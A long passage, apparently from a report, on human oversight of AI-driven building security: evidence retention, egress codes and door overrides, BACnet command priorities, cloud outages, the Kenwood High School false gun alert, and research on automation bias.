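Replay explains individual decisions but doesn't show how often the platform goes wrong, because people mostly ask for it after a complaint. Reviewing a random sample of decisions gives an estimate of the error rate and can also test whether the records are complete. Each quarter, the security manager could pick 20 decisions at random and try to fill in every row of the table for each. If all 20 are complete, the manager can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of decisions have gaps. With 60 complete records, that figure falls to about 5%. This check is a good one to start with because it takes the least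 effort and the first attempt will probably uncover a clock error or a shared login.

An owner and a vendor who review their own system both have reasons to conclude that it worked. They may also share a mistake, such as a wrong map of which camera covers which door. An outside auditor is more likely to notice the mistake, but only if the auditor rather than the vendor chooses the cases. A vendor that will not hand over its model could still rerun those cases while the auditor watches. Without stored inputs, the auditor can do little more than read the vendor's summary. Outside audits are also too expensive to do often.

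### How long to keep the evidence

All of this favours keeping everything for years, and for written records the cost is no obstacle. At five kilobytes per badge event, the example building would produce about 37 gigabytes a year. But its 300 cameras, at two megabits per second each, record about 6.5 terabytes of video a day, or 194 terabytes in 30 days.

The stronger objection is privacy. A year of badge records shows when each employee arrives, who visits the medical room and which colleagues keep entering the same office. A thief or a curious manager could misuse that history long after any dispute about a door has ended. KESQ's article similarly argues that schools need to keep footage long enough to handle late reports and preserve evidence, but should let routine footage expire.

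The burden is also uneven. In the earlier example, each night worker set off a false alert about every four working days, or more than 50 times a year. If the platform keeps those alerts indefinitely, a cleaner builds up a long record of "suspicious" events for doing her job. The platform should therefore record the outcome of every alert and delete harmless ones sooner than confirmed incidents.

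An owner can reduce the conflict by setting different retention periods for different records, subject to any legal minimum for logs. Routine video might be kept for 30 days. The platform could save a two-minute clip for every alert and lock command, including alerts it clears by itself, and keep each clip for a year. At 200 clips a day, this takes about 2.2 terabytes a year, less than a thousandth of the full footage. A clip from the loading bay would have settled the employee's complaint in week six.

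The platform automatically saves clips only of events it flags. For other events, the routine retention period has to be long enough for a theft to be discovered, and a complaint or police request should immediately suspend deletion of the relevant footage. The KESQ article adds that an exported clip leaves the system's control, so the school should record who exported it, when and why.

The owner can delete a video without breaking a tamper-evident log if the log contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the clip rather than the clip itself. Anyone who still has a copy can use the fingerprint to prove that it is the original. Card numbers need more protection because there are few enough of them that someone could calculate the fingerprint of every card in the building and look for a match. The platform should therefore combine each number with a random secret before calculating the fingerprint,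 and delete the secret when the record expires.

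## Manual overrides built into doors and building controls

Complete records might show, six weeks later, why the inner corridor door did not accept the employee's card for nine minutes, but they would not have helped her open it at the time. Whether she could have opened it herself depends mainly on which side she was on, because building codes require a way out that works without the platform but rarely require a way in.

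### Doors that let people out

Free egress means anyone can leave through a door at any time without a key, special knowledge or permission. Most doors with card readers provide it mechanically. The reader controls the outside handle, while the inside handle always opens the door. According to iDigHardware, a website about door hardware and building codes, US model codes do not count such a door as a special locking arrangement and generally do not require it to be connected to the fire alarm.

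A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside. People inside can still leave through a door with a fail-secure lock if it has an ordinary inside handle. Some fire doors need fail-secure locks because the latch has to hold the door closed against the fire.

An electromagnetic lock holds a door shut from both sides, so the International Building Code (IBC) specifies how people must be able to release it. The IBC is a model code that US states and cities adopt with their own changes. Section 1010.2.12 of the *2021 International Building Code* (2021) covers locks that a sensor releases when someone approaches from the inside. In case the sensor misses the person, the door also needs a manual device within 5 feet, 40 to 48 inches above the floor, with a sign reading "PUSH TO EXIT". Pressing the device must directly interrupt power to the lock,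 "independent of other electronics", and the door must then stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds. The door must also unlock when the lock loses power, or when the fire alarm or sprinklers activate. In a fire, it stays unlocked until someone resets the fire alarm.

The phrase "independent of other electronics" means that the button must be a switch in the circuit that feeds the magnet. Pressing it cuts the current, so the magnet releases the door regardless of what the software does. A cheaper design, in which the button sends a request to the door controller, does not comply because the button does nothing if the controller has crashed or the platform has set it to ignore exit requests. If a backup battery also feeds the lock, the switch has to be between the battery and the lock.

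The rule therefore protects people even when the software is wrong, because the button works the same way whether the platform's score was 0.75 or 0.05, and whether or not the baseline has drifted. The 30 seconds also prevent the problem described earlier, in which the platform locks a door again two seconds after a guard releases it. After 30 seconds the platform may lock the door again, so people who arrive later have to press the button themselves.

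Anyone who checks a door against the code needs to know which edition applies, because the 2024 edition renumbered these sections. The City of Austin's *Electrical Locking System Guideline* (2024) gives both sets of numbers.

| Arrangement | 2021 IBC | 2024 IBC | What unlocks the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door hardware release | 1010.2.11 | 1010.2.10 | Using the handle or bar, which cuts power to the lock; power loss |
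| Sensor release | 1010.2.12 | 1010.2.11 | Sensor, exit button, fire alarm, sprinklers, power loss |
| Delayed egress | 1010.2.13 | 1010.2.12 | Pushing, after a delay; at once on sprinklers, fire detection or power loss |
| Controlled egress in health care | 1010.2.14 | 1010.2.13 | Sprinklers or smoke detection, power loss, a staff switch |
| Stairway doors, from the stair side | 1010.2.7 | 1010.2.6 | In the 2024 edition: fire alarm, power loss, a signal from the fire command centre or main entrance |
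| Elevator lobby doors | None | 1010.2.14 | Fire alarm, except from a manual box; power loss; a remote switch |

"Section 1010.2.11" thus refers to door hardware release in one edition and sensor release in the next. Inspectors can also apply the wrong rule. One installer complained in a comment on iDigHardware that inspectors repeatedly made his firm add a motion sensor, an exit button and a fail-safe lock to doors whose mechanical handle already let everyone out.

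Since September 2024, Austin has required building permits to state how each electrically locked door responds to a fire alarm, sprinkler activation and power loss, and where someone can override the lock. An owner of an integrated platform could add how each door responds to a lock command from the platform.

An override also has to work when someone needs it. The Minnesota State Fire Marshal's *Sensor release of electrically locked egress doors* requires monthly tests of both the sensor and the button. The tester has to cover the sensor before testing the button, because otherwise the sensor unlocks the door as the tester walks up and a dead button goes unnoticed. With monthly tests, a button that fails at a random time stays broken for about two weeks on average before anyone finds out. The connections to the fire alarm and sprinklers need only an annual test, so a fault there lasts six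 months on average.

### Doors that make people wait

Delayed egress locks, which some shops use against theft, hold a door shut for a short time after someone tries to leave. Under the 2021 edition, a push of no more than three seconds must start an "irreversible process" that opens the door within 15 seconds, or 30 where the local authority approves. An alarm sounds at the door. Because the process is irreversible, neither a guard nor the platform may cancel the countdown, even to stop a thief.

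The code allows these locks only in buildings with sprinklers or automatic fire detection throughout, and either system must remove the delay immediately when it activates. After that, the lock may be re-armed only by hand. A platform that automatically restored the delay when it classified the emergency as over would break this rule.

Hospitals may keep a door locked against people inside it, for example in memory care, maternity or children's wards. Such a door must unlock when sprinklers or smoke detection activate, when power is lost, or when someone uses a switch, often at the nursing station, that directly breaks power to the lock. All clinical staff must also be able to open it. iDigHardware notes exceptions for psychiatric and cognitive treatment areas and for systems that prevent child abduction, where the fire, power-loss and switch releases can be absent. Without those releases,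 opening the door depends on the emergency plan and on staff with keys, codes or cards.

In those wards, a platform that suspended a nurse's card because she had worked unusual hours could leave her unable to evacuate patients. The owner should exclude the ward doors from automatic permission changes or give every nurse a mechanical key.

### Lockdown against evacuation

On most doors, a lockdown can keep intruders out and still let people leave, because it can disable the outside readers while the inside handles keep working. These two aims conflict where leaving one space means entering another, as in a stairwell.

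On 17 October 2003 a fire started on the 12th floor of the 37-storey Cook County Administration Building in Chicago. Security staff told occupants over the public address system to leave by the stairs. People coming down the southeast stairway met firefighters at the 12th floor, and one firefighter told them to go back up. The doors above were locked from the stair side. When the fire crew opened the 12th-floor door, smoke and heat entered the stairway. The governor of Illinois commissioned an independent review of the fire, James Lee Witt Associates' *Cook County Administration Building Fire Review*.

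One person found that the 27th-floor door had not latched, and some people escaped through it. Thirteen others did not get out, and six of them died. Rescuers found them about 90 minutes after the first alarm.

Security Magazine's *Lessons from a High Rise Fire* (2004) describes a building that kept its stairway doors locked for security. As a manual override, security officers were supposed to take master keys from the lobby desk, walk up and unlock the doors, though the plan covered only floors below a fire. James Lee Witt Associates judged this plan unrealistic, and the timeline supports that judgment. People in the stairway called the emergency number at 5:18 p.m., and the caller stopped responding less than seven minutes later. After climbing 12 floors, officers would have needed more than 12 minutes to unlock the 25 floors above the fire, even at 30 seconds a floor.

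The review names four factors that directly contributed to the deaths: the locked doors, the lack of sprinklers, the opening of the 12th-floor door and the fire department's failure to search the stairs. It concludes that correcting any one of them would have prevented the deaths. Nobody can test that, but some people escaped through the unlatched door, which is strong evidence that unlocked doors would have saved lives.

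Signs in the building warned that the next exit was in the lobby, but 48% of the occupants who answered a survey did not know that the doors would lock behind them. In tests after the fire, the heat-operated devices that should have opened the smoke louvres failed 46% of the time, which is a good reason for regular testing of the kind Minnesota requires.

No AI was involved in the deaths, and preventing them would not have required a platform. But a platform could recreate the same danger by locking stairway doors during a suspected intrusion. The 2024 rules guard against this by requiring the doors to unlock from the stair side when there is a fire alarm, a power failure or a signal from the fire command centre or main entrance. The doors stay latched, so they still hold back smoke, but people can open them with the handles.

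Unlocking stairwell doors during an alarm weakens security. A building designer commented on iDigHardware that his tenants did not want people from other companies on their floors, and the site's author confirmed that those people could enter during an alarm. An intruder in the stairwell could get in too. Another commenter noted that NFPA 101, a competing code, allows an alternative with fewer open floors, whose requirements include keeping at least one door in every five floors unlocked at all times. Both arrangements accept some risk of intrusion to avoid trapping people in smoke. This is the right priority because guards can deal with an intruder later.

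If an elevator lobby has no direct access to an exit, earlier editions of the IBC required at least one door out of it to allow egress, which often let any visitor walk into the tenant's offices. The 2024 edition allows fail-safe locks on those doors. The locks must release when the fire alarm activates, unless someone triggered it with a manual fire alarm box, the small wall-mounted device that anyone can pull.

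The likely reason is that a visitor could otherwise get into the office just by pulling the box. Faking a signal from a smoke detector or sprinkler takes more effort. Under the exception, someone who notices a fire before any detector does has to rely on another person to unlock the door, so the code requires smoke detection in the lobby itself, a remote unlocking switch and a two-way communication system. According to Austin's summary, the person at the other end must be constantly available and able to unlock the door.

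### Sixteen levels of command in building controls

Some fans and dampers have a hand switch on the motor panel that disconnects the automatic controls, the closest equivalent to a door's exit button. Otherwise, staff usually override the equipment by sending a BACnet command with a higher priority than the existing one. This override is itself software, but it runs in the controller next to the equipment rather than in the platform.

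The OPC Foundation's *3.2.1 Command Prioritization* explains that controllers need to rank commands because a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician may all try to set the same object. The 16 priority levels described earlier are slots in BACnet's priority array. The object uses the value in the highest-priority occupied slot, with level 1 ranking highest. As Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains, a program releases a slot by writing NULL ("no value") to it. If every slot is empty, the object uses a default value called Relinquish_Default. A command that specifies no priority goes to level 16.

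The level names show who is supposed to use them. Level 1 is for manual life safety, level 2 for automatic life safety and level 8 for a manual operator. Other names vary by vendor. For example, level 15 is "available" in Beckhoff's list but reserved for scheduling in Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022).

In this example, an AI optimiser adjusts a damper, a movable plate that controls the flow of air through a duct, to save energy. The damper's Relinquish_Default is 15% open. The percentages in the table show how far open the damper is.

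| Time | Event | Level 2 | Level 8 | Level 16 | Damper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Optimiser sets 30% | – | – | 30% | 30% |
| 10:00 | Operator opens it fully to clear paint fumes | – | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 10:20 | Optimiser changes its command to 20% | – | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 10:30 | Smoke control closes the damper | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 11:15 | Smoke control writes NULL at level 2 | – | 100% | 20% | 100% |
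| 12:00 | Operator writes NULL at level 8 | – | – | 20% | 20% |

The operator can override the optimiser but not the smoke control system. Siemens' *HVAC Room Control* gives a similar example at level 2, in which nobody can switch a fan because of smoke. This limit is deliberate, since an operator who wants to clear paint fumes may not know there is smoke in the duct. A firefighter with level 1 access could still override the automatic system.

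At 11:15 the damper fully opens again because of a command issued at 10:00, without anyone deciding that the command is still appropriate. The slots store values but not the reasons for them. If the optimiser also released its slot after 12:00, the damper would go to its default of 15%.

### Three ways to defeat the ranking

The array ranks commands by number, whether or not a person sent them. If an integrator configures an AI optimiser to write at level 7, its commands override the operator's at level 8. The operator's screen may show that the controller accepted the command even though the damper doesn't move.

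Level 8 is more likely, because some software uses it by default. The OPC Foundation's *B.5 Write with priority* covers the translation between BACnet and OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data. It recommends level 8, "Manual Operator", as the default for commands that arrive through OPC UA. An AI program connected this way would have an operator's authority unless somebody changed the setting. KODE Labs' *commanding points*, a manual for a cloud building platform, also assigns level 8 to its "Override" action. That makes sense when a person clicks it, but an automated routine using the same action would have the same rank. Schneider Electric (2020) instead documents a default of 16, which an installer can change, for writing an object's value. These manuals only describe settings, so they can't show how often an AI program has locked out an operator.

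An installer may also have a legitimate reason to raise the optimiser's priority. If the schedule writes at level 15, as in Johnson Controls' list, an optimiser at level 16 has no effect while a scheduled command is active. Placing the optimiser at any level from 9 to 14 would solve this and still let the operator override it.

Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes a management platform in which users can command or release only the priority levels their privileges allow, so an owner could deny the optimiser's account everything above level 9. But Chipkin's *BACnet*, a troubleshooting page, notes that any BACnet device or program can write to the writable properties of another device. The platform's privileges therefore don't restrict a program that bypasses the platform, unless the controller itself checks who may send commands.

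The second fault is an override that nobody releases. If the operator goes home at noon without writing NULL, the damper stays fully open for weeks, wasting heat, while the optimiser keeps sending commands at level 16 that have no effect. An optimiser that learns from the results may also model the building's response incorrectly. The operator could set an end time for each override, where the software allows it. Another option is a visible reminder. The manual page *Controlling BACnet priority levels* describes a screen where an icon turns orange when a command occupies level 8 or higher.

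An override can also disappear too soon. According to Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, all slots are empty after a restart. A brief power cut could therefore cancel the operator's command before the painting is finished, and the damper would then follow the optimiser's next command.

The third fault occurs when two writers share a slot, because a slot holds only one value. Suppose the operator opens the damper fully at 10:00 and a comfort program, also using level 8, sets it to 40% at 10:15. This overwrites the operator's command, so when the comfort program writes NULL at 11:00, the damper drops to the optimiser's 20% instead of returning to 100%. EnOcean's *Datapoint Update Priorities* gives a similar example without separate priorities, in which someone manually sets a room to "occupied" and the next scheduled change sets it to "unoccupied". A forum answer about the building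 control software VOLTTRON, in the thread *volttron actuator agent rpc revert not working*, advises against writing at the same priority as an existing building automation system.

Some values have no priority array. In Siemens' platform, a new command to one of these values overwrites the old one. If the optimiser sends a new temperature setting every five minutes, an operator's change lasts five minutes at most. To keep the change in place, the operator has to stop the optimiser.

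An owner can test for all of this in an afternoon. The operator overrides a damper at level 8, waits for the optimiser's next few commands, checks the damper itself and then releases the override. If the damper moves before the release, probably either two programs are sharing the slot or one has higher priority than the operator.

### When the network or the cloud fails

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a command during routine maintenance that accidentally disconnected all of the company's data centres. Facebook (2021) reports that an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The failure also took down the address system that Facebook's internal tools needed, so engineers could not use those tools or connect remotely. They had to go to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

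According to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, some employees could not enter buildings and conference rooms because their digital badges had stopped working. Security engineers said they could not get to server areas. Facebook's account does not mention badges, but it confirms that activating the secure access procedures for people working on site took extra time. The company considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That may be right for a data centre, but the people who repair the access control system should at least be able to reach the equipment without it.

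In SecurityInfoWatch's *Quelling Security Customers’ Internet Outage Fears* (2025), written after outages at Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, Brivo's founder Steve Van Till explains that a device in the building usually stores a copy of the permissions and can lock and unlock doors without the internet. During an outage, messages to staff stop and permissions can't be changed, so a card reported stolen in that time may still open doors and a new employee's card may not. Van Till also says that a properly configured lockdown system has local analogue buttons that need no internet connection.

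He sells such systems, but his main caveat counts against his industry's newest products. If a company has replaced guards with cloud-dependent AI agents, the agents' work stops during an outage, and the people who used to do it may have left.

Local controllers can also fail together. In November 2024, UC Santa Barbara's *Service Disruption* (2024) reported that new code had reached three door panels several weeks early. When technicians began removing it, other panels detected a change and loaded the new code too. At the time of one update, ten buildings still needed resetting. At some customers of the access control vendor ProdataKey (2025), cards and automatic opening times stopped working while the cloud management site continued to run, so a manager looking at the site could easily have assumed that the doors were fine. Restarting the controllers fixed the problem.

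Other systems depend on a server more than a buyer might expect. The University of Alaska's *Lenel Access Control (Card Swipe) Partial Outage* (2026) records that card readers around the Fairbanks campus had problems for about two hours in August 2026, until staff restarted a server. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *buildingcard access issues* told staff to use keys for doors that should have opened on schedule. Campus police also lost access to alarms and fire panels through the system, although the notice does not suggest that the fire alarms themselves had failed. Phone credentials can also depend on the vendor's cloud. Avigilon's *Users may experience mobile credentials not working* attributes one partial outage to a limit in that cloud, which left some users unable to see their doors in the app.

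A buyer should ask what happens to the platform's last command when the connection drops. If the platform had just locked the corridor, the controller might keep it locked until someone intervenes. The controller could instead return to normal permissions after ten minutes without contact, but then an intruder who cut the network cable would only have to wait ten minutes. The time limit is probably better for an office corridor, but may not be for a room where drugs are stored. Similarly, the optimiser's last value for the damper stays at level 16 after the optimiser goes offline, so a local program should release that slot if no new command arrives for, say, 30 minutes.

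The simplest way to find out which door controls work without the network is to disconnect it for an hour on a quiet day and test them. The test should include a card, a phone, an exit button and the lockdown button, because each may depend on different equipment.

### What these overrides do not cover

The exit rules would have helped the employee only if she had been trying to leave. If she was at the loading bay and wanted to go back to her desk, the card reader was on her side of the door and the exit button was on the other. The stairway rules are an exception because they let people in from the stairs, but only in an emergency.

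Owners have to arrange their own override for entry. Missouri S&T's *Card access outage and procedure update* describes special keys for doors with electronic access. Department chairs and directors hold keys for their own areas, and the university police and access control office have them too. A guard with such a key could have let the employee through in a minute or two. An electromagnetic lock has no keyhole, so it would need a key switch that cuts its power. But a stolen key works until someone changes the lock, and a mechanical lock keeps no record of who opened it.

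Opening one door also does not change the platform's decision. If the platform still classifies the employee as an intruder, it may reject her card again at the next door, and a guard would have to restore her access in the software or escort her.

A switch on a lock also cannot cancel an alert that has already been sent. If the platform has alerted the guards or the police to an intruder in the corridor, cutting power to the lock lets the employee out but does not stop them from coming to find her. Someone has to realise that the alert was false and then contact them to cancel it.

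## How human reviewers check alerts, and where the checks fail

After a reviewer recognises that an alert is false, everyone who might act on it has to learn this too. At Kenwood High School in Maryland in October 2025, three reviewers cancelled within about two minutes a gun alert triggered by a bag of chips. Police still arrived 17 minutes later, drew their guns and handcuffed students.

### Who sees an alert, and what they may do

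Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) outlines how the district reviews alerts. Software from the vendor Omnilert searches camera images for objects that look like firearms. Safety staff in the district's central office review each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, they notify the police. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations for information only.

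The district's outline leaves out an earlier check. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the company's monitoring team looks at the image first and forwards it if it appears to show a gun (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*).

| Question | Baltimore County in October 2025 | What a designer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert? | Omnilert's team, then district safety staff, with administrators and police officers copied in | Which recipients may decide, and which may only read |
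| What do they see? | A still image, a short video and the camera's location | Whether the video shows enough to identify the object |
| How long do they have? | Review is immediate, with no published limit | What happens if nobody answers |
| What may they do? | Validate or cancel | What a reviewer who can't tell should do |
| Who learns the result? | Everyone who received the alert | Whether the people who would respond also learn it |

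If reviewers can only "validate" or "cancel" an alert, an unsure reviewer must either send armed police or ignore a possible gun. A third option could open the live camera and call in a second reviewer, with a time limit on the decision.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he finished a bag of Doritos and put it in his pocket. The times below come from the school district, except the dispatch time, which comes from a later lawsuit.

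| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
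| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the chip bag.

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the search. That is probably a mistake, since the district, Omnilert and the students' lawsuit all place it before the police arrived.

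The district's reviewers followed the process and correctly disagreed with both the software and the vendor's staff, possibly because they had better evidence. Omnilert's spokesperson described its team as reviewing an image, whereas the district's staff also received a short video. A few seconds of movement may show that what looks like a gun in a still image is a crumpled bag. If the video made the difference, system owners should give it to the first reviewer too.

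Omnilert told CBS News that its involvement ended once the event was marked as resolved, and that the system had "operated as designed". The superintendent at the time also said the program did what it was supposed to do. Both statements reasonably describe the detection and the first reviews, but the alert was still on people's phones, and nothing in the process stopped one of those people from restarting the response.

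The warning also became more certain as people passed it on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, says the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. The officers arrived in response to a report of a person with a weapon.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained that the system was ineffective and unfair to students of colour. The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of the office's November 2025 report. Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

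The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The report says that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. She noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking with police, who told her that officers had already cleared the grounds.

She therefore lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to make the decision. The district had sent her the information, but in a separate message that she had to notice while looking at something more alarming.

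The investigators could not verify the district's training. Staff told them that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the district supplied no attendance logs. According to UA.News, the report says the principal had received no Omnilert training. An owner who wants to show later that reviewers were competent should keep training records as well as alert records.

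The report recommends that the district:

- review how many people receive alerts;
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format;
- train executive staff and police twice a year on the notification protocol.

The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. Its earlier plan relied mainly on reminders, including one in the annual safety training. Training is probably the weakest of the three measures because, unlike changing the recipients or the screen, it relies on memory. A principal taught to call the safety office first would have to remember to do so months later, while looking at what might be a student with a gun.

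WMAR-2 News reports that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved. A cancellation in the school's software therefore cannot recall officers unless it reaches the police dispatcher.

### Fewer than one alert in 100

The inspector general's report says that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99% false positives, but an alert can be correct and still need no police response, such as one about a police officer's own holstered gun. Still, harmless objects presumably triggered most of the alerts.

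WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports a claim by the students' lawyer that the county has 12 false positives a day. If that is right, each of the district's 9,500 cameras produces one about every 26 months on average. The detector could therefore look very accurate at any single school and still send the central reviewers a dozen false gun alerts a day, the same base-rate problem that affects behaviour baselines. At that rate, fewer than one alert every eight days would need the police.

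According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. Reviewers should not read this as a 90% chance of a gun, because in a system where fewer than one alert in 100 needs the police, most high-scoring alerts may still be for harmless objects. The district could check this by grouping past alerts by score and counting how many in each group involved a gun. Until someone has done that, it would be better not to show reviewers the rating.

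### Hand position or the look of the bag

Omnilert and the inspector general explain the detection differently. The company's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. He said the image still looks like a gun to most people, but that the company could not release it under its privacy policy. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips.

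The inspector general's report says the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". It attributes the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers. This description would fit someone putting an empty bag in his pocket.

The two accounts overlap on how Allen held the bag but disagree about whether its appearance mattered. Press coverage of the report mentions no test that could settle this. One such test would be to rerun the model on the stored image with the bag edited out, and then with the hand in another position. Without such a test, both explanations are guesses about what a neural network responded to. The difference matters because a ban on shiny packaging would not help if the model reacts to hands near pockets.

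The report also found no bias, on the grounds that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group, for instance if it detects objects less reliably against darker skin or in poorer light. A count of false alerts by group would be better evidence. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which is a separate question that no test of the software can answer.

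### What the students allege

Allen and the three friends who were with him sued on 17 November 2026, and no court has ruled on their claims. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the complaint names the school board, the county, Omnilert, the principal, the safety director and police officers, and alleges unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence, among other things.

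According to the complaint, the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation and questions whether she had the authority. School officials say she did not know about the cancellation. If she knew, the district needed a rule about who may reopen a cancelled alert, and if she did not, it needed a better way of telling her.

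The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns. Their lawyer asks why the ten police department recipients did not pass on what they knew. According to the complaint, as reported in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, one officer said "It's the Omnilert" after the search. If so, at least some officers already knew the system by name as a source of such calls, but this did not change how they approached the students.

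The students want damages and a ban on the district's use of Omnilert until it improves training and protocols. Omnilert has apologised for what they went through. It told WMAR-2 News in a statement that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

### Failures at other points

In December 2025, a gun alert triggered by a clarinet sent Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, into lockdown. The vendor, ZeroEyes, has human analysts check each detection before it alerts a school, and they approved this one. The Washington Post reported that the student was in costume and was holding the clarinet like a rifle. A teacher in the building would have known it was a dress-up day, but a remote analyst probably could not have.

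A remote analyst and a local reviewer make different mistakes. The analyst has more practice with images of guns, and the local reviewer knows the building. Using both helps only if the second reviewer has information that the first lacked. If each reviewer wrongly passes 10% of false alerts and their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both. If both look at the same misleading still image, the share could be close to 10%.

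Reviewers also face a harder task than their training pictures may suggest, because the software forwards the images that most resemble a gun. Face recognition poses a similar problem. In August 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket acted on a wrong face match. A shop worker can compare the stored photograph with the customer, but a wrong match usually involves two people who look alike, so the comparison is least reliable when the software is wrong. The worker also has to compare them quickly, with the customer standing there.

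Omnilert's software did not detect the handgun that a student used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, so there was no alert for human reviewers to check. AI Directory's *nashville school shooting survivor sues ai gun detection vendor* reports that the district had approved a contract worth more than $1 million in 2023. A district spokesperson said that the shooter was too far from the cameras for an "accurate read".

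That explanation leaves open whether the gun appeared in any footage. If it did, a person watching the right camera might have noticed something the software could not classify. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that a survivor is suing Omnilert and the company that installed the system. An owner can look for such gaps in advance by having someone carry a replica gun past every camera at several distances, with the building empty and the police informed.

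### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The district's reviewers at Kenwood did not show it when they rejected a high-scoring alert within two minutes. Experiments suggest that an owner cannot count on reviewers to avoid this bias. However, most of the good experiments come from medicine, and none of those described here tested security guards.

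In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors had an average diagnostic score of 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received only correct advice. All of the doctors had been trained in using AI, so training alone did not protect them from the errors.

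In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases an expert abandoned a good first estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make these errors larger.

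An older experiment found a much bigger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans, each with a category supposedly suggested by AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The effect was probably smaller in Rosbach's study because the experts had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

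People also stop looking for events that an automated system doesn't report. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. Both groups' instruments showed the same information. A guard who relies on alerts may likewise stop checking the camera wall.

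A guard who handles mostly false alerts may more often make the opposite error and dismiss a real one. If one alert in 223 is real, as in the earlier badge calculation, a guard who dismisses every alert without looking will almost always be right. People who are trying to do well also miss more when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

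Some of those misses were hasty button presses. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the effect of rarity largely disappeared when people could take back their previous answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people still missed many rare targets in more complicated images, even when they could correct their answers. An "undo" button for dismissed alerts takes little effort to add, so it is worth having even if it only helps reviewers correct slips.

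### The claim that operators miss most events after 20 minutes

Security vendors often justify automated detection with a statistic on how much activity an operator watching video misses, usually given as up to 45% after 12 minutes and up to 95% after 22 minutes. The citation generally leads to *Buyer Beware*, a 2002 article by Ainsworth in the trade magazine Security Oz, which does not report a controlled experiment.

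A better source for the claim that attention drops after 20 minutes is *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools*, a 1999 guide that Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the US Department of Justice. It describes experiments at Sandia about 20 years earlier, in which people watched monitors for particular events. According to the guide, most people's attention had fallen well below acceptable levels after 20 minutes. The guide doesn't give the percentage of events missed or describe the experiments in enough detail for a reader to check the conclusion.

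Attention declines during monotonous watching. Mackworth demonstrated this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The rate changed little after that, so they still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. Real cameras show more complicated scenes than a clock hand, so the decline in a control room could be larger or smaller.

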